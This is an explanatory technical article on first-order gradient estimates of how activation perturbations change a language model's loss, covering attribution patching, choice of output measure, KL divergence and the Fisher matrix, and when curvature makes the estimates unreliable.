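# First-order gradient estimates of how activation changes affect a language model's loss

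## What is predicted and how the estimate is computed

A language model computes many intermediate vectors, called activations, as it predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers often want to know how the prediction would change if one of these vectors were disturbed by noise or replaced with its value from another text. They can measure this directly by making the change and running the model. A first-order gradient estimate predicts the resulting change in the model's loss without that run, by multiplying the proposed change by the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. One backward pass through the model gives this gradient for every activation, which is enough to estimate the effects of millions of possible changes. Because the gradient is a local slope, the error grows with the size of the change. Accuracy also depends on which activation is changed.

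The main users of these estimates are researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. They need to know which parts of a model matter for a given behaviour, and there are usually too many to test one by one.

The models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and start a vector at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head takes a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions and adds a transformed version to the stream. An MLP layer, a feed-forward network made of thousands of units called neurons, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary,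 and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one place in the network for one token position, such as the output of one attention head in layer 7 at the tenth token. The output measure is the number whose change researchers want to predict. It is usually cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is measured in nats, and a probability of 0.5 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69.

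The estimate uses the gradient of the loss with respect to an activation. With the weights and the prompt held fixed, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of the activation, through every path from there to the output. Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the weights, the learned numbers that stay the same for every text. Activation gradients take no extra computation because, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, an ordinary backward pass already computes them as intermediate terms. *Weight Patching* (2026) computes an estimate from each kind of gradient. It multiplies a difference in activations by the gradient with respect to activations, and the difference in weights produced by post-training by the gradient with respect to weights.

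### The formula

Let a be an activation, L(a) the loss as a function of it, and δ a perturbation, meaning a change added to a while the rest of the model recomputes normally. The true effect is

ΔL = L(a + δ) − L(a).

With g for the gradient of L at a, the first-order estimate is

ΔL ≈ g·δ,

the dot product of gradient and perturbation. This is the first term of a Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the same pair of equations for any single number read from the model's output, so the loss is only one choice. The value a at which the gradient is taken is the base point.

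Suppose an activation has two entries, with gradient g = (0.3, −0.1) and change δ = (0.5, 1.0). The predicted rise in loss is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.05 nats. If the correct token had a probability of 0.50, that should fall to about 0.476. The estimate depends strongly on the direction of δ. A perturbation of the same length would have a predicted effect of 0.35 nats if it pointed along g, and zero if it were at right angles to g. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have hundreds or thousands of entries.

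### Kinds of perturbation

Nothing in the formula restricts where δ comes from. Researchers use it for at least six sorts of change.

| Perturbation | δ | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | ε, a random vector | a chosen size |
| Replacement from another prompt | a′ − a | a run on the other prompt |
| Ablation to zero | −a | nothing |
| Ablation to the mean | ā − a | an average over many prompts |
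| Autoencoder reconstruction error | â − a | a trained autoencoder |
| Steering vector | αv | a direction v and a strength α |

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) adds isotropic noise, which favours no direction, to activations inside GPT-2. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) instead adds noise to the vectors of certain input tokens, then replaces an activation deeper in the model with a value from another run. The δ at that activation is therefore a replacement, a′ − a, however random the input noise was.

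Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and measures the true effect. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs. The model processes a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and stores its activations, then processes a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"), and then processes the corrupted prompt again with one activation restored to its clean value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the restored activation carried information relevant to the answer. Attribution patching estimates this effect to first order. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt and moves the activation towards its clean value, while *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) takes the gradient on the clean prompt and moves the activation towards its corrupted value. The two changes in activation are exact opposites, but the gradients are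 taken at different points, so the estimates need not be equal and opposite.

The reconstruction error in the table comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called latents. The reconstruction â never matches a exactly, and the estimate predicts how much the mismatch changes the loss. It also applies to switching off a single latent: if the latent contributes z times a direction d, then δ = −zd. Olmo and colleagues used this estimate in training their autoencoders, so that the choice of latents depended on estimated influence on the loss as well as on size. They also used latents as steering vectors by normalising the direction, multiplying it by a strength such as 50, and adding the result to the activation.

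### What the estimate costs

An exact measurement takes one forward pass for each activation tested. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass, after which each estimate takes only a multiplication and a sum. Noise and steering vectors don't involve a second prompt, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough.

Nanda calculated the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, and the speed-up is 30,000-fold. He concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because the search can be done more efficiently. Patching each head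 at all positions together would take 1,200 passes, which reduces the speed-up to 300-fold, and only the heads that matter would then need a finer search.

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind. At one forward pass per second, measuring them all would take about 85 years. Averaging effects over many prompts would multiply that time by the number of prompts. They therefore use the estimate as a filter. They compute it for every combination, sort the results by absolute size, and take exact measurements starting with the largest.

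### When estimates add up

The estimate is a dot product that is linear in δ, so the estimates for parts of a perturbation sum to the estimate for the whole. The heads of one layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, where they share the same gradient, so the estimate for replacing the layer's entire attention output is exactly the sum of the estimates for its heads. The same holds for the neurons of an MLP layer and for one component's outputs at different token positions.

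That exactness holds only for the estimates, not for the true effects. Zhang and Wang note that when two activations change together, the second-order part of the true effect contains cross terms, because changing one activation alters the gradient at the other. Two heads in the same layer can each have a small effect alone and a large one together, and summing first-order estimates will not reveal the large joint effect.

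Even to first order, the estimates for replacing activations in different layers can't simply be added, because later activations depend on earlier ones. Suppose a head in layer 7 outputs a number x, a head in layer 8 outputs y = 2x, and the loss is 0.1y. On the other prompt, x is higher by 1, so y is higher by 2. The estimate is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 nats for replacing x and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 nats for replacing y. Each estimate is exact on its own because the example is linear, but their sum of 0.4 nats counts the same change twice. Replacing both raises the loss by only 0.2 nats, because replacing x already produces the change in y.

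The sum of 0.4 would be right for a different experiment, in which y receives an extra shift of 2 on top of whatever change the new x causes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) writes the output measure as F(t), where component i receives an added shift tᵢδᵢ and later layers recompute. Attribution patching estimates each component's isolated effect, which is the change in F when its own t goes from 0 to 1 and all the others stay at 0. These isolated effects are enough to rank components, but not to support a claim about a whole group of components spread over several layers.

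### From network pruning to attribution patching

The formula comes from pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller and faster, and was later applied to language models. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), LeCun and colleagues used a second-order Taylor expansion to choose which weights to delete. They dropped the first-order term because they reasoned that training drives the gradient towards zero.

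In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) brought back the first-order term to estimate how much an image network's loss would change if they set one feature map (the output of one filter) to zero. Computing this exactly required one evaluation per feature map, and VGG-16, a standard network of the time, has 4,224 of them. They approximated the size of the change by the absolute value of gradient times activation, which is |g·δ| with δ = −a. A gradient that averages to zero over many examples still varies from one example to the next, and they found the typical size of the product more informative than its average. In their implementation, scoring with Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long as scoring with this approximation. They also assumed that the parts were independent, but acknowledged that they are not.

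Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied the score to transformers in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They multiplied each attention head's output by a mask variable and differentiated the loss with respect to the mask. This gives the head's output times its gradient, the same expression Molchanov and colleagues used. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could prune up to 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT, an early language model, without a noticeable loss in performance. Surprisingly, this order worked better than one based on the measured effect of removing each head alone. The result supports using the score to decide what to prune, but it doesn't show that the score accurately predicts the effect of removing a single head. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied the same score to a model with 66 billion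 parameters, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used it to find circuits, the small subnetworks responsible for a particular function, in image networks.

Nanda developed attribution patching at the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2022. It replaces −a in the formula with a′ − a, which changes what the estimate measures. Zeroing a component tests whether the model needs it for anything, including things unrelated to the behaviour under study, such as recognising that the text is English. Using two prompts that differ in one detail keeps most of that constant, so the estimate concerns only the components that carry the difference. Syed and colleagues extended the method from components to the connections between them, which are far more numerous. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes attribution patching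 as a common substitute for activation patching.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers test the estimate by computing it for many perturbations and comparing the results with the measured true effects. How accurate the estimate appears depends on the metric. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of estimated and true effects fall on a straight line, whatever its slope. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same calculation to the ranks of the effects instead of their values. Relative error, in the form Zhang and colleagues use, divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute true effects.

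Consider four imaginary heads with true effects of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 nats, and three sets of estimates for them.

| Estimates | Pearson | Spearman | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20, 0.05, 0.025, 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.40, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.11, 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 52% |

Estimates that are all half the true size have perfect correlations but a poor relative error. In the middle row, the one large effect is right and two small ones are swapped, which barely lowers the Pearson correlation because the large value dominates it. The bottom row has the order right but misses most of the largest effect. A correlation alone would therefore not show that a method is off by a constant factor, and Syed and colleagues report the slope of the fitted line along with R², the square of the Pearson correlation. Olmo and colleagues rank the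 absolute values |g·δ|, so their coefficient does not test whether the estimate has the right sign.

The Pearson and Spearman correlations between estimated and measured effects are sometimes similar. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a Pearson correlation of 0.089 and a Spearman correlation of 0.097 in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

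The right measure of accuracy depends on how the estimates are used. For a filter like that of Kramár and colleagues, only the order of the estimates matters, mostly at the top, so Zhang and colleagues also report how many of the ten largest true effects are among the ten largest estimates. Nanda adds that false alarms harm a filter much less than near-zero estimates for important components, because a later exact measurement will expose the false alarms, but nobody will go on to measure the missed components. Someone who wants to know how many nats an autoencoder's errors add to the loss has to look at relative or absolute error. But relative error can be enormous for a single component with almost no true effect, even when the absolute error is trivial.

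## How the output measure shapes the gradient

The gradient g in the estimate g·δ depends on how researchers measure the model's output. For the same perturbation δ, the estimate can be exact under one measure, far too small under another and zero under a third. These differences start at the logits, where the gradient has a simple formula.

### The gradient of cross-entropy loss

Let z be the vector of logits and c the correct next token. The softmax function gives token i the probability

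pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

so the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c, is

L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_c.

Differentiating the first term with respect to zᵢ gives pᵢ. The second term contributes −1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. If y is a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else, the gradient at the logits is

∂L/∂z = p − y.

In the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, each wrong token's entry is its probability. The correct token's entry is its probability minus one, so it is close to zero when the model gives that token a probability near one. The entries sum to zero because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

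The chain rule carries this gradient back to an activation. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation. Then

g = Jᵀ(p − y).

The backward pass computes this product layer by layer without building J. An activation can affect the predictions at its own position and at every later one, so the gradient of the total loss is a sum of such products, one for each of these predictions.

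Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits (2, 1, 0), and the first token is correct. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the loss is 0.408 nats, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). If the first logit falls, the estimated rise in loss is 0.335 times the size of the fall.

| Fall in the first logit | True rise in loss | First-order estimate |
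| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 1.144 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 3.919 | 1.674 |

The estimate is 85% of the true effect in the first row and 43% in the last. As the logit falls, the correct token loses probability and the slope of the loss steepens from 0.335 towards 1, but the estimate uses the initial slope throughout. When the logit rises, the estimate overstates the effect. Raising the first logit by 2 has an estimated effect of −0.670 nats, which is impossible because the loss is only 0.408 and can't go below zero. The true effect is −0.342 nats.

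### A lower bound on the change in loss

In all four cases the true effect is greater than the estimate. This is true of any change to the logits. The function log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, and subtracting z_c doesn't affect its curvature. A convex function never drops below its tangent, and the first-order estimate follows the tangent, so

ΔL ≥ g·δ.

The same bound holds for any activation that maps linearly to the logits, since a convex function of a linear function is still convex. In a transformer, that is the final vector, which the model multiplies by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Most models get this vector by rescaling the residual stream by its size, which is a nonlinear step. For earlier activations, the curvature of this step and of any layers in between can make the true effect larger or smaller than the estimate.

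Where the bound holds, the error also has an exact formula. It follows from an identity that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove as part of a method for choosing steering vectors:

ΔL − g·δ = KL(p ‖ p′) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / pᵢ′),

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the change. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are the same. In the three rows of the table it comes to 0.029, 0.474 and 2.245 nats.

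The correct token doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the error is the same whichever token is correct. If the second token were correct, lowering the first logit by 2 would reduce the loss by 0.856 nats. The estimated reduction would be 1.330, so the gap would again be 0.474. The formula also explains why adding zero-mean random noise to the final vector raises the loss on average, even though the estimates average to zero.

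### Probability, log-probability and logit difference

Other output measures start from different gradients at the logits. The table gives them for the three-token example.

| Output measure | Gradient at the logits | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy loss | p − y | (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) |
| Log-probability of the correct token | y − p | (0.335, −0.245, −0.090) |
| Probability of the correct token | p_c(y − p) | (0.223, −0.163, −0.060) |
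| Logit difference, first minus second token | 1 and −1 for the two tokens, 0 for the rest | (1, −1, 0) |
| KL divergence from the unperturbed output | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

Log-probability is the negative of the loss, so its estimates have the same errors with the opposite sign. The logit difference is linear in the logits, so the estimate is exact for any change to them, and any error must come from earlier layers. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals their logit difference, since the term log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) cancels.

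The choice of output measure matters most when the model is confident. With logits of (10, 1, 0) and the first token correct, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first logit is only −0.00017. Lowering that logit by 10 has an estimated effect of 0.0017 nats on the loss, but the true effect is 1.55 nats, about 900 times as large. The logit difference falls by 10, exactly as estimated. A researcher who ranks attention heads by their estimated effect on the loss could therefore miss an important head on the prompts the model handles best.

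The gradient of probability is close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1, because it contains the factor p_c as well as y − p. Zhang and Nanda found a related problem in exact activation patching. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary", and used corrupted prompts with one name swapped. Earlier work had identified two heads that work against the correct answer. Both had effects more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads when measured by logit difference, but only one did when measured by the change in probability. A probability that is already low can't fall much further, whereas a logit difference can. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, they detected both heads with either measure. They recommend logit difference, partly because it can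 be used to detect components that hurt performance.

The logit difference can be divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means fully restored performance. For a single pair of prompts, this multiplies every estimate by the same constant and doesn't change their ranking.

However, logit difference ignores every token except the two being compared. In the three-token example, raising the third logit by 5 leaves the difference between the first two at 1, but the loss rises by 2.66 nats because the third token takes most of the probability. The first-order estimate of this rise is 0.45 nats, which is much too small but not zero. Logit difference is therefore useful for finding the components that determine which of two known answers gets the higher logit, but it is a poor measure of how much a perturbation damages the model's predictions in general.

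### KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

KL divergence from the unperturbed output covers the whole vocabulary and doesn't need a correct token. A first-order estimate of it is always zero. To see why, write p for the unperturbed probabilities, which stay fixed, and p(δ) for the probabilities after the perturbation:

D(δ) = Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ(δ).

The first sum is constant. The second term, with its minus sign, is cross-entropy with p in place of y, so its gradient with respect to the logits is p(δ) − p. This is zero at δ = 0, and multiplying it by Jᵀ gives a zero gradient at every activation in the network. Syed and colleagues make the same point without algebra, noting that KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when nothing has changed, so the unperturbed model is at a minimum.

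This ruled out KL divergence for their gradient method, so they used task-specific measures such as logit difference. ACDC, the earlier circuit-finding method in their comparison, can use KL divergence because it runs the model for every connection it tests. Their method recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

The gradient of KL divergence at the logits is zero only if the reference distribution is the model's output at the base point. Zhang and Nanda measure KL divergence from the clean run while patching activations into the corrupted run. If the base point is also in the corrupted run, as in Nanda's version of attribution patching, the gradient at the logits is p_corrupted − p_clean, which is generally not zero. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean prompt, where the gradient of this measure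 would be zero.

When the first-order term is zero, the leading term is the second-order one:

D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Jᵀ(Diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

F is the Fisher matrix, and Diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To first order, the perturbation changes the logits by Jδ, and δᵀFδ is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. So a perturbation that shifts all the likely tokens' logits equally has almost no effect on the prediction. In the three-token example, the formula gives 0.028, 0.445 and 2.784 nats for falls of 0.5, 2 and 5 in the first logit, against true KL divergences of 0.029, 0.474 and 2.245. The estimate is close for the first two falls and too high for the third.

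A second-order expansion normally requires second derivatives of every layer between the activation and the output, but *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) proves that an expansion of the KL divergence doesn't. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the KL divergence is F plus the layers' second derivatives multiplied by the gradient of the KL divergence. That gradient is zero at the unperturbed point, so the Hessian there is exactly F, which uses only first derivatives of the network.

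By the formula, a perturbation of length ε in a random direction has an expected KL divergence of ε²/(2d) times the trace of F, where d is the number of entries in the activation and the trace is the sum of F's diagonal. But the divergence varies greatly between directions. Wang and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix for residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small, which have 768 entries. By an entropy-based count, the median number of directions that mattered was about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, although they could compute these figures only within a 50-dimensional approximation. Most of a random vector's length therefore lies in directions that barely affect the output, and a perturbation of the same length along a sensitive direction can change the output far more.

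The Fisher matrix can also supply an output measure for a first-order method. *Jacobian Scopes* finds the direction in which a change to the final vector most affects the predicted distribution, and uses the vector's component along that direction as the output measure. This measure has a non-zero gradient, so a single backward pass scores every input token. *Jacobian Scopes* tested these scores on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, one of English passages and one of German-to-English translation. The test replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell.

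This score, or a similar one based on the length of the final vector, significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is surprising because the baselines use the correct token and neither score does. Some margins were small, such as 1.32 against 1.28 for gradient times input with Llama-3.2 1B on the English passages. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over many points, did best for Gemma-3 4B on translation. The test only covers how tokens are ranked, so it doesn't show whether such a measure predicts the size of an effect.

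### Cancellation across tokens

Researchers usually average estimates over many tokens or prompts, which lets positive and negative values from different inputs cancel. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each prompt pair's estimate before averaging. However, they define a component's true contribution by taking the absolute value after averaging. A component that raises the output measure on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half therefore has a true contribution of zero but receives a high score. When the scores are used to filter components for further testing, this error only adds an unnecessary test.

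With cross-entropy loss, training causes first-order effects to cancel across tokens. Suppose a researcher adds one fixed vector v to the activation at every token, as in steering. The mean first-order effect is v·E[g], where E[g] is the mean gradient over tokens. If the model has a trained bias at that place, a learned vector that it adds at every token, then adding v to the activations is the same as adding v to the bias. E[g] is therefore the gradient of the average loss with respect to the bias. At a training optimum this gradient is zero, so the mean estimate is zero for every v, including vectors that would greatly increase the loss.

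As an example of what the average hides, suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.5 at every position and one other token the remaining 0.5, and A is correct half the time. Suppose we then lower A's logit by 1 at every position.

| | First-order estimate | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is correct | 0.5 | 0.620 |
| A is wrong | −0.5 | −0.380 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.120 |

The per-token estimates have the right signs and roughly the right sizes, but their mean does not predict the mean effect because the first-order terms cancel. The mean effect, 0.120 nats, comes entirely from curvature and equals the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. This equality holds for any model whose probabilities match how often each token actually follows, because averaging the change in −log p over those frequencies gives the formula for KL divergence. It holds even when there are nonlinear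 layers between the activation and the output.

Squaring the estimates before averaging prevents the cancellation. In the example, half the mean square of 0.25 is 0.125, close to the true mean effect of 0.120. This works because the average of (p − y)(p − y)ᵀ over tokens drawn from p is Diag(p) − ppᵀ, the matrix at the centre of F. Using tokens from real text instead gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which can be very inaccurate for a single token. With logits of (2, 1, 0) and the first token correct, the squared gradient for the first logit is 0.112, while the true curvature is 0.223.

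Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, applies this reasoning to quantization, which rounds a model's weights to a few bits each to save memory. Rounding changes a layer's weight matrix by ΔW. If the layer's input at token t is xₜ, its output changes by ΔW xₜ, with a first-order effect of gₜ·ΔW xₜ on that token's loss. Because these effects nearly cancel on average in a fully trained model, Xu estimates the rise in average loss from half the mean square:

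(1/2n) Σₜ (gₜ·ΔW xₜ)²,

where n is the number of tokens.

The formula also applies to activations, because ΔW xₜ is a perturbation δₜ of the layer's output, and any other δₜ can replace it. The reason for the cancellation applies only in part. Training drives the mean effect to zero for perturbations that a change to the trained weights could produce, which are fixed linear functions of the layer's input or, if the layer has a bias, fixed vectors. An autoencoder's reconstruction error varies with the text in more complicated ways, so its mean effect is zero only to the extent that the model's probabilities are correct in each context. The argument also doesn't cover text unlike the model's training data, or measures that training didn't optimise, such as logit difference.

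Xu's experiments give little evidence about real models. They simulate one layer with 96 inputs and 96 outputs on 512 artificial tokens. When gradient sizes varied greatly between tokens, ranking the inputs by activation size found 38.9% of the most sensitive tenth, while weighting by squared gradients found at least 99.4%. But the simulation defined true sensitivity by a formula that contained the gradients, which gave the second ranking a built-in advantage. The "excess loss" in the quantization comparison is also the value of the quadratic formula that the new method minimises, not a loss measured by running a language model.

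## How large a change can be before curvature dominates

A Taylor expansion splits the error of the first-order estimate into two parts:

ΔL = g·δ + ½δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation, δᵀHδ is the curvature along the perturbation δ, and Φ(δ) is the remainder. Doubling the length of δ doubles the first-order term, quadruples the second-order term and, for short perturbations, typically multiplies the remainder by eight. The first-order term therefore dominates for small enough perturbations, unless it is exactly zero.

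### A bound on the remainder

The remainder depends on how much the Hessian changes between a and a + δ:

Φ(δ) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ[H(a + tδ) − H(a)]δ dt.

To bound it, Zhang and Wang assume that the output measure is twice continuously differentiable near the straight line from a to a + δ. They also assume that there is a finite constant L₃ such that, at a fraction t of the way along, the Hessian differs from its starting value by at most L₃t‖δ‖. Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, and the size of a difference between two matrices is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. Under this assumption the integral is at most L₃‖δ‖³ times the integral of t(1 − t), which is 1/6, so

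|Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6.

Most parts of a transformer are smooth enough for this assumption. Softmax is smooth everywhere, and normalisation layers are smooth unless their input has zero variance. GELU and SiLU, two common activation functions, have third derivatives no larger than about 0.78 and 0.31. ReLU, an older activation function, has a kink at zero, so the assumption can fail if the perturbation moves a ReLU unit's input across zero.

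Zhang and Wang checked the bound on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, with 20 prompts each. They estimated L₃ from the Hessian at the start, middle and end of each perturbation. The resulting bound held for 82% of the pairs of head and prompt in GPT-2, where it was typically 3.4 times the actual remainder, and for 95% in Gemma, where it was typically 7.6 times. The exceptions don't contradict the theorem, because three points can only give a lower limit for L₃. Estimating L₃ this way takes more computation than the single forward pass that measures the true effect, so the bound is useful for understanding how the error grows but not for checking individual estimates.

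### Why no single length counts as moderate

Consider a perturbation of length s in the direction of a unit vector u. The first-order term is s(g·u) and the second-order term is ½s²(uᵀHu), so they are equal in size when

s = 2|g·u| / |uᵀHu|.

Beyond this crossover length, the second-order term is larger than the first-order term. The slope g·u and the curvature uᵀHu both vary with the direction, layer, token and model, so the crossover length does too.

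If the correct token has probability p, the loss has slope 1 − p and curvature p(1 − p) as that token's logit falls, so the crossover length is 2/p. This is 3 logits in the example with logits (2, 1, 0), and close to 2 when p is near 1.

Sensitivity varies much more between directions inside the network. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early residual-stream activations towards various directions while keeping their length fixed. They mostly measured how far the residual stream moved near the end of the network, but in some tests they used the KL divergence of the output. Sensitivity measured by KL divergence differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. If KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length, as it does for small changes, a perturbation in the least sensitive direction must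 be about eight times as long as one in the most sensitive direction to have the same effect.

In these experiments the response stayed small up to some angle and then rose steeply. Estimates based on derivatives at the original activation work poorly in this case, because the gradient and the Hessian both describe the flat region and may not show how far away its edge is. The size of the response also varied a lot between prompts. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports similar flat regions in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its preliminary results suggest that the edges are sharper in models trained with more compute, which would make a fixed perturbation length even less informative.

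The effect of a change of a given length also depends on the layer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) moved activations towards their values in a clean run, by the same length at each of six layers. The output margin improved by an average of 0.023 at layer 40, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56. Each layer had its own direction, so the 20-fold range reflects differences in direction as well as depth.

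Zhang and Wang's estimates of L₃ suggest that the curvature is also less stable in some layers than in others. In GPT-2 Small, the median estimate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, and most violations of the estimated bound were in the first layer. This makes sense because a change in the first layer passes through every later nonlinear step. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the medians showed no strong trend with depth.

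The error can depend heavily on the model and component. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found total errors of 1.4% to 1.8% of the total true effect. Zhang and Wang changed the inputs to neurons in Pythia-410M, a small research model, and found a median error of 35%. The two studies measured error differently and used different tasks, so these results don't show that larger models are more linear.

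Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, found that a linear map approximates a single transformer layer well. They also found that the Jacobians of the same layer at different activations were strongly correlated, though some similarity is inevitable because the residual connection adds the same identity matrix to each Jacobian. Curvature may still matter across the whole model, because small changes in slope can accumulate over many layers. If a perturbation raised the slope of each of 30 successive layers by 2%, the slope of the whole chain would rise by 81%. Changes of opposite sign would partly cancel, so the total change could also be much smaller.

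### The case of random noise

We can calculate a typical crossover length for random noise. Let the noise be δ = ru, where r is its length and u is a uniformly random unit vector in d dimensions. The squares of u's entries sum to 1, so each square has a mean of 1/d. The product of two different entries has a mean of zero, because each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the others are.

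The first-order term r(g·u) therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

r‖g‖/√d.

In the second-order term, only the diagonal entries of H contribute to the mean, so it depends on the trace, tr(H), as in the formula for KL divergence under noise:

r² tr(H)/(2d).

The typical size of the first-order term equals the mean size of the second-order term when

r = 2‖g‖√d / |tr(H)|.

With the invented values d = 768, ‖g‖ = 0.05 and tr(H) = 0.5, the crossover is at r ≈ 5.5, where the typical first-order term and the mean second-order term are each about 0.01 nats. At r = 1 they are 0.0018 and 0.0003 nats, and at r = 20 they are 0.036 and 0.130 nats. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) gives 81.59 as the mean distance between two real activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, which also has 768 entries per activation. Noise of that length would be far beyond the crossover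 for the invented gradient and trace.

Averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v with mean zero and identity covariance estimates the trace of the Hessian H without building H, because the expected value of vᵀHv is tr(H). *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses this method for the Hessian with respect to a model's weights. The same method works for activations.

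The crossover for noise is only an average. If H has positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others, its trace can be zero even though individual perturbations have large second-order effects. A perturbation along the gradient also has a first-order effect √d times as large as that of typical noise of the same size. If the curvature in that direction were average, the crossover in the example would be at 154 instead of 5.5.

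Averaging over n independent noise vectors shrinks the standard deviation of the first-order term by a factor of √n but leaves the mean second-order term unchanged, so the crossover happens at a smaller noise length. With 100 noise vectors, the crossover in the example falls from 5.5 to 0.55. A first-order estimate can therefore be useless for the average effect of noise even at a length where it is useful for a single noise vector.

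A high correlation between the estimates and the true effects can hide a large second-order term. Reversing a perturbation changes the sign of the first-order term but not of the second-order term, so for random noise the two are uncorrelated. The mean of the second-order term shifts all the true effects equally, so it doesn't change their correlation with the estimates. Only the term's variation between noise vectors lowers the correlation.

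Suppose the curvature is spread equally over 18 of the 768 directions, the median count that Wang and colleagues found for the Fisher matrix at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of the second-order term is then about a third of its mean. If the remainder is negligible, the correlation between the estimates and the true effects is still 0.95 at the crossover, even though the estimates leave out an average rise in loss as large as the typical first-order effect. A high correlation measured under noise is therefore weak evidence that the estimates have the right size.

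### A score for individual estimates

For a specific perturbation, the size of the second-order term can be calculated instead of averaged. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|),

which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. It is also the length of the perturbation divided by the crossover length in its direction, so halving the perturbation halves the score. A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means that curvature could double the effect or cancel it.

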